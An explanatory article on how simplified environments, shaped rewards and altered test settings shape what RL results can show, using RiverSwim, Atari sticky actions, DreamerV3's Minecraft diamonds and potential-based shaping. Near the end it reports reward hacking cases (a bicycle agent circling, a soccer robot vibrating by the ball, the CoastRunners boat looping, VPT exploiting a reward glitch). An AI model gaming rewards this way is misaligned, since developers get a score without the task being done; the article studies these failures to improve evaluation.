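# How simplified environments and shaped rewards affect claims about reinforcement learning agents' capabilities

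## Why training tasks are altered, and what kinds of claim follow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Programs have learned backgammon and Go this way, and engineers use it to control robots. But learning often fails on the original task, so developers make the task easier during training or reward partial progress. Once training succeeds, they report the result as something the program can do. Part of that result may depend on these changes, and a score alone does not show how much.

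### Agent, environment and return

RiverSwim, a small test problem that Strehl and Littman introduced in 2008, is enough to explain the basic terms. A swimmer is in a river that flows left. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), a paper on forgetting in learning agents, uses a version with six positions in a row.

The swimmer is the *agent* and the river is its *environment*. The swimmer's position is the *state*, and at every step the agent picks an *action*, LEFT or RIGHT. LEFT moves the swimmer with the current and always succeeds. RIGHT moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.35 (0.40 from the leftmost position); otherwise the swimmer stays put or drifts back. After each action, the agent receives a numerical *reward*, which is 5 for choosing LEFT at the leftmost position, 10,000 for choosing RIGHT at the rightmost, and zero otherwise. An episode begins at the leftmost position and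 lasts 200 steps.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. For six positions a table of six probabilities would do, while in larger problems the policy is usually a neural network. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a *discount* that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 10,000 received a hundred steps from now counts for about 3,660 today. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

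### Why learning stalls

Nearly all the rewards in the river task are zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward *sparse* when it is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches a goal it does not know about. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it must find a reward by chance before it can learn from it.

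The time an agent takes to stumble on a reward depends on the task, and can be impractically long. *Space-sampled Value Decay* also describes DeepSea, a grid of N rows in which the agent moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Only one of the 2^N possible sequences of moves, going right at every step, reaches a treasure worth 1. A random policy finds the treasure about once in a thousand episodes when N is 10, and about once in 10¹⁵ episodes when N is 50. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so until the agent first finds the treasure, it has only seen evidence that going left is better.

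In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) distinguish two kinds of sparse reward that are often conflated. Reward can be sparse in space, because few actions earn any, or sparse in time, because it comes only after a long sequence of actions. They solved a simple model in which an agent must end its episode close to a target. When the agent initially misses by a wide margin, training time in the model grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d², where d is the size of that miss in units of the target's effective width. Doubling the initial miss from three widths to six multiplies training time by something like a hundred thousand. The number of time steps hardly matters, because the agent first learns to hit the target and improves its route afterwards.

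The second finding needs some care because the model differs from DeepSea. In the model, only the final position earns the large reward, but many different routes lead to it. In DeepSea, every extra row adds another choice that has to be right, so a longer task is exponentially harder to solve by chance. In both cases, the agent has only a small chance of reaching the reward at all, and a developer has to change that.

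An agent in the river can also get stuck collecting the smaller reward. Always going LEFT earns 5 at every step, or 1,000 per episode without the discount, and the agent discovers this almost at once. Training then makes LEFT more likely, so the agent gets near the far end less often and soon stops encountering the 10,000 reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which uses a version of the river with rewards of 0.1 and 1, reports that agents often end up moving left permanently.

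Always going LEFT is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change to the policy improves it, although a much better policy exists. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) proves this for a task similar to the river, a chain of states in which the agent incurs costs instead of collecting rewards. Each step costs 1 at the left end, 2 anywhere in the middle and 0 at the right end, and every episode starts at the left end. The proof relies on a formula for how total cost changes when the policy becomes slightly more likely to go RIGHT in some state. The change is the product of two numbers: how much time the agent spends in that state, and how much worse or better RIGHT is than LEFT there if the agent follows its present policy afterwards.

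A policy that always goes left never leaves the first state, so changing what it would do in other states has no effect. In the first state, stepping right once earns less reward than staying, because the policy then goes straight back. Every small adjustment is therefore useless or harmful, even though always going right is the best policy when the episode is long enough.

The same trap also occurs outside toy river tasks. One task in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for groups of agents, contains molecules that give a low, steady reward to any agent holding one. Agents learn to hold them very easily, and afterwards they often find it very hard to discover a better strategy.

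### Two remedies, and two tasks

The chain example also suggests a remedy, which is to start episodes in every state and not only at the left end. The product above is then no longer zero in the states that matter. Bhandari and Russo prove that this removes the bad local optima when there are finitely many states and actions and the policy is unrestricted. Their proof assumes exact calculations, whereas real training uses noisy estimates. But an agent that starts some episodes closer to the goal is training on an easier problem.

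Changing the starting point is one way to make the environment easier. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020), a review of outside help for learning agents, lists others: fewer states or less to observe, fewer actions to choose from, and altered dynamics, such as a weaker current. The other remedy is to add rewards for intermediate progress without changing the environment, which is called *reward shaping*. According to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022), these rewards are usually smaller but more frequent, and lead the agent towards the goal. They can also prevent the agent from reaching it. In an example from *Keeping Your Distance* (2019), a reward for being close to the goal created a new local optimum, and the policy got stuck there.

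In *Position: Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) call all such changes, to rewards or anything else, *environment shaping*. They write about robots that learn in simulation, and they think this mostly manual work is what holds the field back. In one experiment, they tested a simulated robot hand in an environment without any shaping. It scored 38,777 after training with all the usual shaping, and 0 after training with a sparse reward and the other shaping unchanged.

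When a developer alters a task for training, there are two tasks involved, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. The *training task* is the version the agent trains on. The *target task* is the one the claim is about, and it has its own measure of success. Suppose a developer weakens the current and gives the swimmer a bonus reward for each new position. These changes are part of the training task, while the target task is still the original river with its two original prizes. Changes that the developer removes before the test are training aids. If the current is still weak during the test, that is a task restriction, and the score measures performance on an easier river.

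### Five claims from one result

The swimmer now reaches the far end. A developer might report this in any of five ways, each more ambitious than the one before.

| Claim | For the river swimmer |
|---|---|
| The policy performs the altered task | It reaches the far end when the current is weak and bonuses are available |
| The policy performs the target task | It reaches the far end against the full current and earns the original prize |
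| The policy performs unseen versions of the target task | It copes with lengths and currents that played no part in its training or design |
| The training method would work on new tasks without fresh human design | Given a maze, and no new bonuses, the same method produces a policy that solves it |
| The agent has a general ability | It can plan, here and elsewhere |

The evidence for a claim about the altered task is the agent's return during training or in a test under the same conditions. One run is not enough, because every training run depends on random numbers, which a *seed* fixes. Repeating the training with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

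To claim that an agent can do the target task, researchers have to run the trained policy with the changes removed and score it by the target task's own measure. A high score on the training task is not enough unless there is proof that the two tasks agree. In *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2020) specify what such a proof must show. If a policy falls short of the best possible return by some small amount in the shaped environment, its shortfall in the original must be at most a fixed multiple of that amount. They prove such a guarantee for their own shaping method, under technical conditions. Most developers have no such theorem for the bonuses they add, so their only evidence is a test on the target task.

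Success on the original task shows that a policy can do it, even if simplified environments or shaped rewards helped during training. That help matters when someone wants to credit the result to something in particular, such as a new algorithm. *Ablation*, which means repeating the training with one component removed, measures how much that component contributed.

A policy can also succeed on the river it was trained on and fail on another. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) notes that researchers had long tested reinforcement learning agents on their own training data, which cannot reveal this failure. *Held-out testing* checks whether the policy still works in environments that nobody used for training or for design choices. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot that unloads dishwashers, where one collection of loaded dishwashers guides the shaping and a separate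 collection is used only for testing. The result supports claims only about the range of variation in the held-out set. If the same generator produced a video game's training and test levels, Chollet counts success on the test levels as "local" generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind.

The first three claims concern a policy, and testing a policy means running it. The fourth concerns the training method that produced the policy, so a test of it also covers the developer's own work. Park and colleagues point out that one general-purpose algorithm, PPO, has been used to train walking robots, dexterous robot hands and racing drones. Each of those successes also took a great deal of task-specific engineering, and many papers describe the finished environment without giving a procedure that others could repeat on a new robot, so the successes may not mean that a general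 recipe already exists.

Chollet distinguishes between handling situations that are new to the system and handling situations that are new to both the system and its developer. Only the second kind of success supports a claim that a system can handle new tasks without fresh human design. The evidence would be a set of tasks that the developers did not know when they settled the method, a fixed procedure for any shaping, and a record of whatever people still had to do by hand. Familiar benchmarks are a poor substitute. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warns that a field that rewards displays of performance risks fitting its techniques to its benchmarks, and that such techniques can be hard to transfer to new problems.

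The last claim, that the agent has a general ability, most needs resisting in the case of the river. The best policy there is to go RIGHT every time. A program that did only that would do as well as any planner, so success on the river is no evidence of planning. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman to make the general point that several descriptions can fit the same observations equally well and differ only on cases nobody has looked at yet. "Plans ahead" and "goes right" predict the same behaviour on this river. To tell them apart, a tester would need tasks where their predictions differ, such as rivers where the agent can see what both prizes are worth and the far one is sometimes too small to justify the swim.

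People readily treat skill at one task as evidence of a general ability because the inference usually holds for humans. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, and Chollet grants that we can safely infer a broader intelligence from that. He argues that the inference fails for machines because their developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A shaped reward is a form of built-in knowledge. A developer who rewards the swimmer for each new position has already worked out that the large reward lies upstream. Evidence for an ability would have to come from a range of tasks unknown in advance to both the agent and its developers, together with an account of how much knowledge and practice the agent was given.

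Evidence for two of these claims does not automatically support both together, either. If one team shows that its policy swims the original river, and another shows that a different policy, trained with a simplified set of actions, copes with rivers it has never seen, nobody has shown that either policy does both. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences can be combined only if the first ends where the second begins, with the same system, conditions and measure of success, or if separate evidence connects them. In his example of a missing connection, vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of invented answers, citing how the tools worked, but a later evaluation found such answers on more than 17% of queries.

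## Listing what was simplified in the environment

To decide which of the five claims a result supports, a reader needs a list of every difference between the training task, the test and the target task. Authors often describe these differences in separate places, including the main text, an appendix and the released code, so the reader may need to check all three.

### Eight places to look

The list can start with observations, because extra information can stand in for a skill. MineRL, a software package that turns the video game Minecraft into a learning environment, includes a task in which the agent must travel to a distant block. According to MineRL's *General Information*, the agent gets a compass that points near the goal, so a high score does not show that the agent can search. Smaller aids are easy to miss. *Optimus-2* (2025), a paper on a Minecraft agent, describes the agent's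 view as completely consistent with a human player's, but also mentions a night-vision effect that brightens the dark.

Reducing the number of *actions*, or combining many into one, shortens the sequence an agent has to find by chance. Minecraft players craft items by opening a menu and dragging materials into slots with the mouse. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) kept that interface for their agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They report that a proficient human needs a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 consecutive actions, for a task such as making a crafting table. An agent with a "craft table" button skips the menu work, so its success is not evidence that it can control a mouse. This matters a great deal if the claim is that the agent plays the game as people do, but hardly at all if the claim is about planning.

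*Scripts* carry out part of the task. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), crafting and smelting succeed automatically if the agent holds the right items and picks a valid action. Scripts do more of the task in Voyager, a Minecraft agent that relies on a language model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) note in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that Voyager runs on a layer of bot scripts written specifically for the game. A success rate for the whole system does not separate the learned part from the scripted part.

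Changes to *physics or game rules* can make each attempt more likely to succeed, as a weak current does for a swimmer. They can also remove situations the agent would have to learn about. For instance, OpenAI Five played the team game Dota 2 with fewer characters to choose from than the full game offers. A strategy that works under the easier rules may fail under the full rules.

*Starting states* near the goal make it easier for an untrained agent to reach the reward. If the test uses the same starts, it doesn't show whether the agent can get that close by itself. *Termination conditions* that stop an episode early save time in hopeless positions and make mistakes easier to learn from, but they hide whether the agent could have recovered.

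Developers can also use a *curriculum*, which sets easier goals first and harder ones later. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes a five-step curriculum in Minecraft, from a single room with a target to four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent trained only on the last task made no progress, while one trained with the curriculum reached an acceptable level. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues automated the choice of goals by tracking how fast the agent's success rate on each one was changing. Testing on the final task alone removes the curriculum, but if the developer still supplies intermediate goals during the test, the agent never has to work out their order.

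Finally, weak *opponents* let an untrained agent survive long enough to earn some reward. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to find food among predators that sometimes wandered at random, then tested it against predators that always chased it. If the test predators had also wandered, a policy that had never learned to escape might have scored well.

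### Two questions for every entry

The first question is whether the change still applies during the test, which separates training aids from task restrictions. The second is whether it alters which behaviour is best. The river task from the previous section gives an example of each combination of answers. Suppose a developer either weakens the current or cuts episodes from 200 steps to five to fit in more attempts. With the weaker current, the best policy is still to go RIGHT every time. Five steps are too few to reach the prize at the far end, so in the short episodes the best policy is to go LEFT.

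| In force during the test? | Alters the best behaviour? | River example | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Weak current in training only | A good test score supports a claim about the target task. How much the aid contributed is a separate question |
| No | Yes | Five-step episodes in training only | A good test score still counts. A poor one may be the fault of the aid, so it does not show that the method cannot learn the task |
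| Yes | No | Weak current in the test too | The policy may have the right strategy, but the score overstates how well it works. The claim has to name the restriction |
| Yes | Yes | Five-step episodes in the test too | The score belongs to a different task and is no evidence about the original one |

The first question usually has a definite answer in the code. The second can be hard, because nobody knows the best policy for a large task. A practical test is to look for a behaviour that increases reward only because of the change. If nobody can rule one out, yes is the safer answer to the second question.

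Some changes are also hard to undo. A policy that can output only 25 simplified actions cannot drag items around a menu, so researchers cannot switch the simplification off and retest it. Changes to actions therefore tend to restrict the task, even when the developer thinks of them as training aids.

### Atari settings that changed the scores

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers test agents on dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviewed how researchers had used the environment and found so many different settings that direct comparisons were difficult or misleading.

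One simplification came from the console, which had no source of randomness. Almost every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random action. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

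Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every time step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They ran the Brute and DQN, a well-known agent that uses a neural network, for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
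| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN when the games had no randomness, but less than a quarter as high when each input had a one-in-four chance of being ignored. Each agent was trained and tested in the same setting, so the Brute's drop wasn't caused by an unfamiliar game. A fixed sequence of actions can do as well as any other policy in a game without chance, but it does poorly when inputs can be ignored. The lack of randomness therefore affected testing as well as training, and it changed which behaviour was best.

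Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions to leave the difficulty unchanged for agents that do not rely on memorising, but they only roughly achieve this. A third method in the same experiment, Sarsa with hand-designed features, lost 18% of its score on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for such agents, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of both DQN and a later agent, Rainbow, but Rainbow stays ahead. Scores from the two settings should not appear in the same table, even if the agents rank the same in both.

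Randomising only the start of each game is a weaker remedy. Some researchers had the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start, and others started it from positions in a human's game. Methods like the Brute still perform well either way, because everything after the start remains predictable.

*Frame skipping* means repeating each chosen action for several frames, commonly four or five. This simplifies the learning problem and speeds up the run. Agents usually still skip frames during the test, so their scores reflect play with a decision only every four or five frames, which rules out strategies that need finer timing. Frame skipping also makes it less clear how much training data an agent used. The Atari 100k benchmark, for example, is named for its limit of 100,000 decisions, which amount to 400,000 frames when skipped frames are included. Machado and colleagues recommend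 counting skipped frames.

Many Atari games give the player several lives. DQN's training episodes ended whenever the agent lost one, but its test episodes ran for the whole game, so the change was a training aid. It can teach an agent to avoid dying, but it can also alter the best behaviour, because an agent whose episode ends at the first death should hardly ever trade a life for points, even in a game where doing so would raise its final score. Machado and colleagues cite work in which the change hurt performance, and they recommend ending episodes only when the game is over.

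Differences in environment settings still complicate comparisons. On Atari 100k, Hafner and colleagues list a mean score of 190% of a human gamer's for the agent EfficientZero and 125% for their own DreamerV3. EfficientZero used information about lives and reset levels early, and DreamerV3 did neither, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap is due to the algorithm.

### The Minecraft diamond result

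DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Hafner and colleagues reported that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a curriculum. To get a diamond, a player must make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, use a stone pickaxe and a furnace to obtain iron, and then make an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world, so memorising a route does not help.

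The paper and the documentation of the released environment, PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env*, together give this inventory:

| Part | DreamerV3's setting |
|---|---|
| Observations | A 64 × 64 image, exact counts of all items held, the highest counts so far in the episode, the item in hand, health, hunger and breath |
| Actions | 25 in total, with a single action for each item to craft, smelt, place or equip |
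| Game mechanics | Faster block breaking; the jump key stays pressed for 200 milliseconds |
| End of episode | Death or 36,000 steps (30 minutes); breaking diamond ore no longer ends the episode |
| Rewards | +1 the first time in an episode that the agent obtains each of 12 items; a small penalty for losing health and the same amount back for regaining it |

The 12 items are the diamond, three pickaxes (wooden, stone and iron), three forms of wood (logs, planks and sticks), cobblestone, iron ore, iron ingots, the crafting table and the furnace. The MineRL competition already used these milestones and gave larger rewards for more valuable items. Hafner and colleagues made the rewards equal. They also added the health reward but did not investigate whether it helped.

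The entries make the task easier in different senses. The original environment stopped as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond, so removing that rule corrected a fault in the measurement. The action list is a larger change. Seven of its actions craft something, and all seven products are on the route to a diamond, so whoever drew up the list had already picked out the recipes that matter from Minecraft's more than 350.

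Speeding up block breaking changes the exploration problem. A player breaks a block by holding down the attack key, and a policy that picks uniformly at random among 25 actions at every step would hold that key for ten steps in a row about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. Hafner and colleagues therefore sped up block breaking, as Kanitscheider and colleagues had, but they do not report by how much in their paper. Faster digging may also change the best behaviour, since it makes tunnelling quicker relative to walking around an obstacle.

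A list of simplifications is best checked against the code, because a prose description can easily be off by a factor of two. For example, the paper gives the health penalty as 0.01 per lost heart, but the documentation gives it as 0.01 per health point, and a heart in Minecraft is two health points. The difference is probably harmless here.

All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. These two results leave very different impressions of the agent's ability. Both come from an easier version of Minecraft, with simplified actions and faster digging throughout. The comparison between algorithms is more reliable because IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO were tested on the same benchmark and never found a diamond. Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, called the result "a major step forward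 for the field" in Scientific American.

Other agents have since collected diamonds with the ordinary controls, and VPT had already done so:

| Agent | Controls | Human data | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (2022) | Mouse and keyboard | Videos of people playing, some with recorded actions | 20% of episodes |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 25 simplified actions, faster digging | None | 0.4% of 30-minute episodes |
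| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Mouse and keyboard | 2,541 hours of play with recorded actions | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |
| Mirror (2026) | Mouse and keyboard | Videos of people playing, with recorded actions for the diamond result | Nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4 |

The VPT figure comes from *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which also reports that the agent practiced in the game for more than 230,000 hours, compared with about 1,400 for DreamerV3. VPT faced harder controls but had far more help in other ways, so the table does not show which algorithm is better.

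In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) restored the mouse, keyboard and crafting menus for Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings without practising in the game. But during the test, a fixed sequence of prompts leads the agent through intermediate tasks towards the diamond, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover that order using milestone rewards. Dreamer 4's 0.7% success rate also comes from only about seven successes in 1,000 episodes, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.3% to 1.4%, includes DreamerV3's rate.

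Mirror is the agent with the fewest changes to the game. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that they simplified neither the actions nor the game mechanics. The agent chooses among more than 4,000 key combinations 20 times per second and also moves the mouse. It had help from a model that had learned from 2,946 hours of Minecraft video. This model generates a picture of what should happen next, and the agent tries to make it happen. Mirror got as far as an iron pickaxe without rewards or recorded actions, but the diamond result used recorded actions.

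*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes environment settings that completely mirror DreamerV3's, but it adds a captioner that puts what the agent sees into words at every step. The captioner belongs in the list under observations.

The inventory should also record how the environment detects a milestone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that VPT exploited a glitch that triggered the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable one. Someone measuring performance by counting rewards would have recorded this as a success.

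### When altered training helps on the original task

A long list of simplifications does not by itself make a result weak. Co-Reyes and colleagues built five small tasks, including hunting deer and making a salad, and always tested the agent on the original versions. In most of their experiments, the agent had to learn in one continuous life without being returned to a starting position, so it could get stuck in a corner permanently. It earned a reward only for completing the whole task.

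They tried two kinds of change. The first, which they call environment shaping in a narrower sense than Park and colleagues do, made the starting conditions or the behaviour of other creatures more helpful. In the hunting task, some deer at first walked towards the agent. Once the agent had eaten those, only deer that ran away were left, so the task became harder without anyone intervening. On all five original tasks, agents trained in these helpful environments did better than agents trained without them, including agents given extra rewards for intermediate progress. One agent given a one-time reward for picking up an axe picked it up and then stood still.

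A rough calculation in the paper shows why such help can matter. Suppose a task has *k* stages of *H* steps each, and the agent chooses among *A* actions at every step. Finding the whole sequence by chance takes on the order of A^(kH) attempts. If the environment first supplies everything except the last stage, then everything except the last two, and so on, the agent needs only *k* short searches, which take about k × A^H attempts in total. With four actions and three stages of five steps, that is about 3,000 attempts instead of a billion. The measured gain was much smaller. In a factory task, a random policy needed an average of 908 steps to reach its first reward in the original environment and 407 in the helpful one.

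The second change made the environment more random, for example by having deer wander about. This made the task easier by repeatedly bringing the agent into new situations. Without resets, the share of test tasks solved rose from 0% to 70%, and with both randomness and resets it reached 95%. But agents did worse when the chance of a random event at each step was 0.5 than when it was 0.1.

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compared an agent trained without added noise to one trained with it, testing both with noise. The name comes from learning tennis indoors, away from the wind, before an outdoor match. They built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy variants, they added small random numbers to the probabilities of what happens next and rescaled them to sum to one, so events impossible in the normal game occasionally occurred. They averaged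 results over 500 trained agents.

In several variants, the agent trained in the noise-free game outperformed the agent trained in the noisy game when both were tested in the noisy one. The same happened with changes that were easier to interpret, such as letting the ghosts in Pac-Man teleport during the test. Because no policy can outperform the best policy for the noisy game, the agent trained there must have failed to find it. The noise had made learning harder, and training under test conditions did not make up for that.

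The effect did not always hold. In one Pac-Man layout, the agent trained without noise did worse, and the two agents had tried noticeably different combinations of situation and action. Across the variants, noise-free training tended to lose when the two agents explored more differently, but the correlation was weak. Bono and colleagues compare the losing agent to a tennis player who has never faced a smash in training. They say the study's main limits are that it covers only Atari games and that its conclusions about classical learning methods may not carry over to agents with deep neural networks.

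## Checking whether a shaped reward changes the task

It is usually hard to tell whether changing an environment alters the best behaviour. Added rewards are easier to judge, because a theorem shows that one kind of bonus never alters the best policies. A three-state task is enough to show how this bonus works.

### A bonus that pays for going in circles

An agent starts in state A and can move between A and B any number of times. From B it can also move to the goal, G, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves earn 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal takes two moves and gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while moving between A and B forever gives a return of 0.

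Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each move from A to B, to encourage progress. Going straight to the goal now returns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. But an agent that never finishes collects the bonus on every second move:

0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The best policy under the new rewards therefore never reaches the goal. To fix this, the developer has to charge the agent for going back. One way is to give each state a *potential*, written Φ (phi), which is a rough measure of how promising the state is. Here the potentials are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for G. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward of

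F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and moving back earns −0.5. A round trip therefore returns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. The final move to G earns 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so going straight to the goal returns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward.

| Behaviour | Original reward | With the 0.5 bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
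| Make one round trip, then finish | 0.73 | 1.63 | 0.73 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

### Why the potentials cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding the potential-based shaping term F to the rewards preserves the optimal policies, whatever the potentials are. Operations research had similar results earlier, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace one to Porteus in 1975.

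The proof is easiest to see by adding up an episode of N steps that passes through states s₀, s₁, … , s_N. The shaping rewards, with their discounts, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

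The agent doesn't influence where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends, γᴺ approaches zero, and so does the middle term, provided the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the middle term is zero when the last state has a potential of zero. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

In slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) adds that it also covers near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible return with shaping also falls 0.1 short without it. Kamalaruban and colleagues asked for this kind of guarantee, and here the fixed multiple is exactly one.

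Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus which does not come from potentials changes the best policy in at least one environment. People often state this too strongly, since the developer's own environment may not be one where the policy changes. In the example, with a bonus of 0.05, looping forever returns only 0.26 and going straight to the goal returns 0.95. The best policy changes only when the bonus exceeds about 0.21. But if the prize at the goal were 0.1 instead of 1, going straight to the goal would return 0.14, and a bonus of 0.05 would make looping better.

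So a bonus without potentials needs its own argument, based on the actual environment and reward sizes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the condition to prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It must be possible to assign each state a value such that, under the new reward, the originally optimal actions achieve that value exactly and all other actions fall short. The bonus of 0.05 meets this condition, with values of 0.95 for A and 1 for B. However, checking the condition requires already knowing which actions are optimal. Developers of large systems don't know this, and they often use bonuses without a proof. OpenAI Five, for example, learned Dota 2 from a table of hand-chosen bonuses.

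### Where the guarantee breaks

The requirement that the last state have zero potential is easy to overlook. The faulty bonus of 0.5 can itself be written as a difference of potentials. If Φ is about −2.63 for A, −2.37 for B and −2.63 for G, the formula gives 0.5 for moving from A to B and nothing for the other moves. These potentials fail only because the one for G is not zero. An agent that finishes is left with the term 0.9² × (−2.63), or about −2.13, while an agent that loops forever never incurs it.

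*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. The same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

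The river task has a time limit of this kind. If the developer uses the swimmer's position as the potential and forgets the rule, the swimmer gets a small extra reward for being far upstream when time runs out.

A constant reward for every step causes the same problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving all states, including terminal ones, a potential of c/(γ − 1). If the agent in the example earned 0.2 per step for staying active, looping forever would give a return of 2, while finishing would give 1.28.

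Training code can also undo the cancellation even when the formula is correct. Some code clips rewards to a fixed range. If clipping replaced negative rewards with zero, the agent in the example would keep the 0.45 for entering B and lose nothing for leaving, so looping would return 2.37, compared with 0.9 for finishing. A reviewer should therefore check the rewards that reach the learning algorithm.

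Giving a bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it in a loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that one-time milestone bonuses can still change which course of action is better. Suppose the example had a side room next to A, with a one-time bonus of 0.5 for entering. Visiting the room before going to the goal would give a return of 1.23, more than the 0.9 for going straight there.

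In DreamerV3's Minecraft experiments, the rewards for the 12 items are one-time bonuses that are not based on potentials. The health reward is close to a difference of potentials, with health as the potential, but it lacks the discount factor γ, and an agent that is healthy when time runs out keeps the reward it received for its health.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. As in the loop between A and B, the agent earned rewards on half of each circle and lost nothing on the other half.

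*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells a case from the 1999 paper in which a soccer robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. If the developers had instead given a higher potential to states in which the robot was touching the ball, the robot would have lost the reward each time it broke contact, so vibrating would have gained it nothing.

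The third case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

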